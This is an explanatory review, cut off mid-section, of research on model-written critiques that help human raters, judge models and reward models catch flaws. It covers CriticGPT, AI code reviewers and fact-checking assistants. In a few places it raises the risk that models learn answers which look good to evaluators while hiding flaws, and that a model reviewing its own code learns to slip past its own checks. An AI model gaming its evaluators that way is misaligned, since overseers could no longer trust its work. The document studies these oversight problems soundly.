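# Natural-language critiques as aids to judge models, reward models and human evaluators: what the evidence shows

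## What is a critique, and why might it help an evaluator?

A critique is a written comment that points out flaws, and sometimes strengths, in an answer. Its writer, whether a person or a model, is called the critic. Teachers critique essays, and programmers critique each other's code. In recent years researchers have also trained large language models to write critiques, mostly in the hope that they will help whoever judges the answer.

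*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The task is to summarize the setting of a short story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. The first summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The full critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The revised summary places the story in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft and changes little else.

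The first summary was more incomplete than wrong, and a hurried reader could easily have approved it. The clue is the story's last two words, "Minecraft Steve". Once someone mentions a video game, a reader can confirm the point in a few seconds.

A sentence like that has four possible users. A human rater can check it against the story and decide whether to believe it. A judge model, which is a language model asked to score an answer or choose the better of two, can read a critique or write its own before giving a verdict. A scalar reward model outputs only a single number for an answer, so it can use a critique only as extra text in its input. A model can also use the critique to revise the answer, and the revised answer is called a refinement. Because a model can also produce a refinement by trying again without a critique, a fair test of critiques for revision has to include that second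 attempt as a comparison.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or choice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train such models to compare two answers in a critique and then name the better one. The terminology is not settled. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, uses "generative" for both general-purpose judge models and specially trained critics, and "semi-scalar" for models that output both a number and a critique.

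### From ratings to a reward

Much of the interest in better evaluation comes from how ratings are used afterwards. OpenAI researchers described the classic procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between six and 36 pairs. Each is a preference pair, meaning two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one.

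The researchers trained a scalar reward model on the pairs, which came from about 33,000 prompts. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No person labelled anything at that last stage, so the raters' judgement, including their mistakes, reached the finished model only through the reward model. The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

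According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, developers now also rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem. For tasks that no program can check, they still use reward models built from preferences. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined both kinds of reward.

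The usual way of turning pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that answer A beats answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e^r, where r may be any number, the probability becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The number r is the reward. (Some methods let it depend on a critique as well as on the answer.) For each pair, training tries to make the following loss small:

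loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the rater preferred A, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater preferred B. Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results, and a single reward can't be interpreted by itself.

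The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss, which in the same example is 0.31 if the label favours A and 0.69 if it favours B. So if A is the better answer, a wrong label pushes the rewards in the wrong direction more than twice as hard as a correct label pushes them in the right one. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but errors that most raters share do not. Saunders and colleagues worried about these shared errors, which may lead a model to learn to give answers that look good to evaluators but contain flaws they reliably overlook.

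A preference pair also carries little information. Saunders and colleagues point out that a person may spend several minutes on a comparison and produce one bit. In the Minecraft case, the pair would record that the second summary beat the first but leave out the reason, which the critique gives.

Reward models and judge models are also used outside training. In Best-of-N, a system samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. Researchers compare evaluators by measuring how often each one picks the answer labeled as better on a fixed test set. Common test sets include RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs, and its harder successor, RewardBench 2, one of the seven test sets that Li and colleagues use.

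### Checking a flaw and finding one

The main argument for critiques is about effort. Checking a flaw that someone has stated is often easier than finding it.

The idea comes from a broader assumption that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: for many tasks, people can evaluate a result more easily than they can produce it. They allowed an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, because checking whether "yes" is right more or less requires answering the question. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

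That exception matters here because a preference label is a choice between two outcomes. Nobody can check the bare verdict "A is better" without redoing the comparison, and a random guess would be right half the time. A critique supplies the missing explanation, but it also creates a new way to go wrong. Li and colleagues start from this problem. A model can pick the right answer and support it with an unsound critique, which is called spurious correctness, and training that rewards only the pick will reinforce the critique as well.

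Checking a critique can take much less work than finding a flaw unaided, as one of the artificial tasks built by Saunders and colleagues shows. The model receives a long logical formula made of clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. One answer set a to false, f to false and g to true, and the critique said that the clause "not g, or f, or a" failed. A reader can check that critique by looking up three values. Without a critique, the reader has to go through the clauses until one fails, and has to go through all of them to be sure that an answer has no flaw.

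Code gives more realistic cases. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) show a program that should open files only inside a folder called /safedir. The program checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's path. The critique from CriticGPT, the critic they trained at OpenAI, was that a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer may well miss the flaw when reading the code, but after reading the critique can confirm it by thinking of a folder called /safedir2.

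Saunders and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They treat the human as a computer with limited time and the model as one with no limit. In ordinary training from human feedback, the model searches for a solution and the human verifies it. With critiques, the aim is to find an answer to which no critic can raise an objection that the human would recognize as valid. The human then has to judge only the objections, which could make it possible to train models on harder problems. However, the analogy assumes that the critic will find any valid objection that exists, which a real critic may not do.

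Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice questions in several stages. In the first stage, participants answered the questions. In the next, they compared two earlier answers and decided on one, and after that they compared two of those comparisons. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance examination, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then to 90.6%, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

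Participants at the later stages could see other people's work, and this pooling explains much of the gain, though not all of it. To account for it, the researchers gave plain answering the same total effort by taking a majority vote over five answers. The vote reached 81.8% in mathematics and 83.6% on civil service examination questions, where the last stage reached 85.9%. The participants were also reading worked comparisons with a proposed answer, which is not quite the same as checking a stated flaw.

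A separate question is whether finding flaws takes less computation than writing the answer, which matters because running a critic adds to the cost of evaluation. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) studied the automatic code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. The reviewer caught a large share of the known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. The test counted only problems that people had already confirmed, so it did not measure whether the reviewer could find new ones. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

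The argument for critiques assumes that someone can put the flaw into words and that the evaluator can check what they say. Most people can tell at a glance that a photograph shows a cat but would struggle to explain why it does not show a dog. Saunders and colleagues suspect that some of what models detect is like this, and they tried to measure the gap between detecting and describing. Checking can also be hard. An obscure claim about an unfamiliar programming library may not help a rater, and a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a sound critique of a bad one. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's judgement when it is wrong and the unaided evaluator would have done better.

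Saunders and colleagues concede that evaluation is "not always easier than generation." Their example is a plan for solving climate change. An evaluator may need answers to hard economic questions to judge the plan, and predictions about the effects of climate change to judge those answers. Each critique gives the evaluator another problem about as hard as the last. For questions like this, the argument gives no reason to expect critiques to help.

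### Precision and recall

Critiques can be good or bad in more than one way. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also reports a problem that isn't there, which is called a hallucinated flaw. The other contains no errors but raises only two nitpicks, which are true but too minor to matter to the evaluation. It isn't obvious which critique is better.

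Precision and recall, two measures borrowed from information retrieval, help to separate these faults. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a critique into its smallest self-contained statements. Precision is the share of those statements that are factual. Recall is the share of statements in a reference critique that the tested critique also covers. The reference critique is meant to be complete.

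Suppose an answer has four real flaws (the numbers are again invented). A short critique that identifies two of them and contains no other complaints has 100% precision and 50% recall. A longer critique with eight complaints, three of which identify real flaws, has 37.5% precision and 75% recall.

Adding a complaint to a critique can never lower recall, because it may identify another real flaw but can't remove one already listed. Precision is an average, so it falls when the next complaint is less likely to be right than the ones before it. This is usually the case, since a critic tends to run out of obvious flaws before it stops writing. However, a critic that stopped early on a very bad answer could have continued for some time without losing precision. In practice, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that longer critiques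 were also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

Published figures for precision and recall may not be comparable, because researchers count differently. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, a nitpick does not lower precision because it is factual, whereas McAleese and colleagues asked their raters to mark nitpicks along with hallucinated bugs. Li and colleagues check a critique against a list of key points and label each point matched, missing or incorrect. Under their formula, a hallucinated flaw does not lower the score if it is unrelated to any point on the list.

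Recall also tends to be easier to measure than precision, because a researcher can plant an error in a text and check whether the critic reports it. If the critic reports a different flaw, only an expert could tell whether it is hallucinated or a real one that nobody had noticed. For this reason, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests automatic reviewers with planted errors, does not measure precision.

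How many comments a critic should make depends on the burden each one puts on the reader. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a comment as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth making if its chance of being right is above about 21%. A nitpick that saves two minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes five.

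Trębacz and colleagues chose precision for a reviewer whose comments go to working programmers, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool. For automatic checks during training, they favour recall and tolerate false alarms. Raters whose labels feed a reward model fall somewhere in between, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would suit these raters best. A proper experiment would repeat the whole round of data collection and training at each setting, which they judged too expensive.

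## Do critiques help people find flaws they would miss?

The simplest test is to ask people to look for flaws and show critiques to only some of them. Saunders and colleagues did this in 2022 with summaries like the Minecraft one. Each summary covered one topic from a passage of up to 3,840 tokens, or a little under 3,000 words. Raters hired by OpenAI wrote as many different criticisms of each summary as they could, with no time limit.

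Some raters worked unaided, while others saw up to eight distinct critiques from a model trained to imitate human-written ones. The critiques were ordered by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. Raters could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries. For the others, the same person wrote an honest version and a misleading version with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. These three kinds of summary, each shown with or without critiques, made six conditions. Six raters worked on each question, one per condition, and none of them had seen the passage before.

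Raters who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. They found something to criticize in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone. They also gave lower ratings. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but the raters also reported more major and critical flaws.

In an earlier trial, the researchers varied the number of critiques. Raters reported an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes in all three conditions. The first four critiques added 0.32 flaws and the next four added 0.25, so the benefit was still increasing at eight.

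### Why plant flaws?

If raters simply accept whatever the model writes, these counts of reported flaws will rise even when the critiques are wrong. The researchers could not check the flaws against right answers, because there is no independent standard for what a summary of a story's setting has to include.

The misleading summaries avoided this problem. Their writers knew what was wrong with each summary, wrote down the critique a careful reader should make, and later checked whether each rater had made it. Raters got no credit for accepting false criticisms. Raters with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without help, and each figure has a standard error of five percentage points.

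The same writers judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms made with help and 73% of those made without, so help barely changed the raters' precision. But raters with help made more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 as calculated from the published averages.

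The evidence is weaker for valid flaws that the writers had not thought of themselves. Raters found 0.24 of these per summary with critiques and 0.18 without, a difference smaller than its margin of error. The best evidence that critiques helped therefore comes from the planted flaws, though raters missed more than half of those even when shown eight critiques.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to harder work. The raters needed at most about ten minutes for a summary, and they could have found the flaws by reading more carefully. The model was trained on critiques written by the same group of contractors, and Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as using the model to make its own teachers more careful. People still rated the model's critiques as less helpful than human ones.

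The researchers also tried to make the critiques easier to check by adding supporting quotations. The quotations saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the phrases that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

### Training CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written for its users. Their critic, CriticGPT, started from the same model as ChatGPT. It learned from people's ratings of critiques, whereas the earlier critic had only imitated critiques that people wrote.

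The work began with contractors inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describing each one as if they had caught it in a review. They could also run an existing critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractors rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw. They also rated its overall quality.

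Inserting bugs made these ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and agreed more when they had one. Critics trained without any inserted bugs performed much worse in automated tests.

The rest of the training followed the usual procedure for human feedback, except that the reward model scored critiques. It learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the critic towards critiques with higher predicted scores. (Other researchers reward a critic when its critique leads to a better revision, but CriticGPT's training did not involve revisions.)

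Reinforcement learning led the critic to make fewer false claims but also to leave out real problems. On naturally occurring bugs, the critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT. To recover some of the lost recall, the researchers added a search, called Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs each time the critic writes a critique.

A critique in this format is a series of quotations from the program, each followed by a comment. The search makes the critic begin a quotation and samples four ways of continuing. The reward model scores the four, and the search keeps the best two. It then makes the critic add another quotation to each of these, again with four continuations, which gives eight new critiques. Two more rounds bring the total to 28. From these, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

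rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights,

where rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.5 and one with four comments has a score of 1.1. If the length modifier adds 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, and the search selects the shorter critique. If it adds 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, and the search selects the longer one. A longer critique is selected only if its reward score drops by less than the modifier for each extra comment. Changing the modifier lets the researchers trade precision for recall without retraining the critic. They tried four settings, which produced averages of two to five comments, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results.

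### What CriticGPT found

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the tests. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

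On programs with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more bugs than human contractors did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. In a more realistic test, on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because some didn't know particular programming libraries and some of the bugs were hard.

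However, every natural mistake in that test was one a contractor had already caught during ordinary rating. The test was therefore fairly easy for the human reviewers and included none of the natural mistakes that people usually miss.

The researchers also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. Each contractor started with a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones.

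| Reviewer | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and hallucinated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

In the teams, the person mostly filtered out CriticGPT's false claims. CriticGPT alone would also have made fewer false claims in a shorter critique, but at the same level of comprehensiveness the teams made fewer than it did at any search setting. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, so the filtering did not visibly improve the overall ratings.

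Another experiment tested more directly whether critiques reveal flaws that people miss. The researchers took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless" and asked CriticGPT to critique them. CriticGPT had trained on code, but most of these answers did not involve code. If it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers a second time without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

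The gap is large, but the two percentages describe different sets of answers. The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it reported a problem in half of the answers it read, for example, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of all those answers. CriticGPT may also have helped both by picking out suspicious answers and by telling the contractor where to look. A second review of the same suspicious answers without the critiques would have separated these two effects and given a fairer comparison.

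In one setting, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors identify correct code. The researchers collected solutions to difficult programming contest problems and gave contractors pairs in which one solution passed the official tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The researchers suspected that the critiques didn't help because of an imbalance in computation, since they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would be difficult for people, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. Saunders and colleagues had also found no clear gain when they used model-written critiques to help people compare answers.

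This null result matters because the contest problems had a known right answer. In most of the other experiments, a critique succeeded if a person agreed with it or preferred it, or if it caught an already known bug.

McAleese and colleagues report several other limits. The programs were short and usually fitted in one file, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. The inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and of different kinds, and before the search was added, the critic had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It still hallucinated flaws quite often. The researchers did not train a model on labels that people had produced with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels and then to a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the labels.

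### Do reviewers stop looking elsewhere?

A critique can also affect the parts of an answer that it doesn't mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all professionals, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and recorded which lines the developers commented on. They analyzed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

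In one condition, developers reviewed the program alone. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which was given only a simple request for a detailed review. In the last, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers who worked alone. ChatGPT's reviews already covered 42% on average, so the developers added little. They mostly stayed with the places ChatGPT had pointed to. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who worked alone.

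Their reviews did contain more problems, an average of 11.8 against 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly unimportant. Two experienced developers rated each problem's severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the other problems ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments called a piece of code sound and suggested it might benefit from explanatory notes. But ChatGPT missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

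When developers received the ideal review, they kept almost all the planted problems in their final reports. So they could recognize a real flaw once someone pointed it out, which is consistent with the main argument for critiques. But they also kept most of ChatGPT's comments, 7.1 out of 8.8 on average. Neither kind of review saved them time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

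The study by Tufano and colleagues was small and tested a critic that was not trained for the task, so it does not refute the earlier experiments. In their statistical model, ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. The gain that Saunders and colleagues reported, from 27% to 45%, multiplies the odds by 2.2, which is just outside that range. A smaller real benefit would be compatible with the data.

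The finding about attention is harder to dismiss, because neither of the two OpenAI experiments measured where people looked. Their raters may have narrowed their search in the same way and still performed better because they had a better critic. As a remedy, Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted their own comments.

### Critics at work

Critics have since become ordinary tools for programmers. They usually comment on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

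Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say CriticGPT was not suitable for this kind of work. Their team built a later reviewer that can read the rest of the codebase as well as the proposed change, and can run the code. When GPT-5 had access only to the proposed change, it found many important problems but also reported many that were not real. With the codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training made the reviewer's comments less likely to be wrong or trivial.

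One reason to favour precision, as this team did, is that a comment can take a long time to check. The very experienced engineers Trębacz and colleagues hired to assess the reviewer found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz also described comments on her own code that seemed wrong at first, and that she saw were right only after investigating for an hour. In the earlier example, checking a comment took five minutes and the comment saved an hour. If checking takes an hour instead, even a correct comment saves no time overall.

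Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues track this difference because the same underlying model both writes and reviews code, and it might learn to write code that gets past its own checks. They consider the rates similar enough to suggest that this has not happened.

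Several other organizations have measured how developers respond. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, followed more than 54,000 comments over a year at the software company Atlassian. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) covers a tool at the appliance maker Beko, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares suggestions from AI agents with those from human reviewers.

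| Source | What counted as a response | AI reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | Author changed the code | 52.7% | – |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (Atlassian) | Comment led to a change in a later version | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Google) | Comment resolved (estimate) | About 40% | – |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Beko) | Comment labelled "resolved" | 73.8% | – |
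| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | Suggested code adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |

These figures don't show how the tools rank, because each row counts something different. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, and can fix a problem without adopting the reviewer's exact code. The comparisons with human reviewers are more useful because they use the same measure for people and AI, and people do better in both. But human and AI reviewers raise different kinds of points. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

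How often developers act on review comments can stop being a good measure of the comments' quality if a tool is built around it. At Atlassian, one language model writes the comments, a second removes those that do not fit the code, and a third removes those that seem vague or unlikely to lead to a change. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues trained the third model on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether developers had changed the code in response. It therefore favours comments that developers tend to act on, and may remove a correct warning about a problem that is tedious to fix.

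Atlassian's reviewer also reduced the number of human-written comments by 35.6%, and the median pull request went through 30.8% faster. The researchers count the drop in comments as a saving in work. The number of comments can't show whether they are right, because people would also write fewer if they had stopped looking beyond what the tool reported, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did.

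Anthropic favours precision as well. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check the reported bugs to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this may understate the error rate, because an engineer in a hurry may ignore a bad comment instead of marking it. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system.

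*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports less encouraging results from 3,109 pull requests written by AI agents. Developers accepted 45.2% of those that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the gap to noisy comments that gave developers little to act on. People may instead have chosen to review the changes they already wanted and left the less promising ones to AI reviewers. A good review can also correctly lead to a pull request being rejected.

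None of these response rates show whether the developer would have found the problem anyway. Trębacz and colleagues come closest to the outcome that matters when they mention that fewer accepted changes at OpenAI later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure or comparison group.

In some cases, a critic clearly looked where people would not have. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find a flaw that, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong.

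The scientists did not always check such claims thoroughly. One thought a reviewer's claim seemed correct but had not read all of the code. Another checked a claim by asking Claude Code, a coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues also noticed developers at OpenAI beginning to rely on the reviewer, and warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. That inference is particularly bad when the reviewer is tuned for precision, because it leaves out low-confidence findings.

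## Do critiques make people's ratings more accurate?

Raters can find more flaws in an answer without judging it more accurately. In the experiment on summaries, raters who saw critiques gave the model's own summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, while raters without critiques gave them 5.6. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra flaws changed the raters' sense of quality. The result doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate, because nobody knew what the right ratings were.

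Ratings could fall for other reasons. The critic had to critique every summary, including perfect ones. Someone who has just read eight complaints may rate a summary lower even if the complaints are trivial or wrong.

To help train a reward model, critiques have to lower the ratings of bad answers more than those of good ones, since only comparisons between answers count. Suppose a rater gives 6.0 to a sound summary and 6.2 to one with a hidden flaw. If critiques lower both ratings by 0.7, the flawed summary still rates higher. If they lower the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.2, the sound summary rates higher, at 5.8 to 5.0.

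### Choosing between two answers

Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure accuracy directly. Raters chose between two answers, with or without critiques, and the researchers treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques made individual raters significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques helped slightly, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Raters with critiques also chose faster. The researchers gave up on this design because it needed much more labelling to show an effect.

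A panel of five is a better standard than one person, but not a very good one. If each member picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all tend to miss the same flaw, the panel will miss it too. A rater who notices that flaw with the help of a critique will disagree with the panel and be marked wrong, so the test undervalues critiques in the cases where they matter most.

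This makes the positive result for human-written critiques fairly convincing and the null result for model-written ones less so. However, an early version of CriticGPT also failed to help people choose between two programs in an experiment where the right answer was known. Both experiments tested actual critiques, but the larger studies of human accuracy that followed have mostly tested other kinds of help, such as verdicts, explanations and quoted evidence, so they provide only indirect evidence about critiques.

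### Fact-checking with a model's help

In the most detailed of these studies, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to its users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the right answer. The researchers then recruited raters online without selecting them for skill at fact-checking.

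The assistant was a version of Gemini trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether the evidence supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 75%.

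The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But people were more accurate when the model's confidence was low, so the researchers used the model's answer if its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority vote otherwise.

This left people with 280 sentences. They judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the model. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The rise is small because people decided only about 15% of the sentences, so a lead of 11 points there adds 1.6 points overall. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may have inflated the result slightly.

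They then tested whether the assistant could help people judge those 280 sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output. One group saw a debate, made up of one full output with arguments that the sentence was accurate and another with arguments that it was not. In the table, "higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from raters working alone.

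| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% (higher) | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
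| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The figure of about 45% follows from the others in its row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%.)

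Only the selected evidence, shown with the search results it came from, made people significantly more accurate overall. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the model was right but much less accurate when it was wrong (over-reliance), and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters also sometimes failed to use correct advice (under-reliance). Even with the most persuasive form of help, they misjudged 14% of the sentences that the model had got right.

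The debate did not cause over-reliance, but it does not seem to have helped raters. They may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other form of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides.

None of these groups saw an actual critique. The model's reasoning comes closest when the verdict is "inaccurate", because it then explains what is wrong with the sentence, whereas with an "accurate" verdict it is a defence of the sentence. A critique probably works partly as evidence and partly as a verdict, since it can point the rater to something they can check but also implies that the answer is bad.

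It is also unclear exactly why the evidence did no harm. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, but the evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been sound. In that case, raters who saw only the evidence could have reached the correct conclusion.

In a further round, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Those working alone did somewhat better on the sentences the model got wrong, but those who saw the model's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

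### Does the benefit last?

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and used their majority vote for the 280 sentences. Overall accuracy was then 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the voters worked alone.

Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the 89.3% came from the first round and the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, individual raters working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. By then the evidence gave them no clear benefit, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Dividing the sentences between people and the model still helped, and overall accuracy was 90.3%.

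The help that works best for a beginner may not suit someone with more experience. This matters for critiques because people who label training data often do the same task for months, while most experiments measure each participant only once.

### Showing people the model's best guesses

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar gains on a wider range of questions, covering general and expert knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. They used GPT-5-mini as the model and recruited members of the public online as participants.

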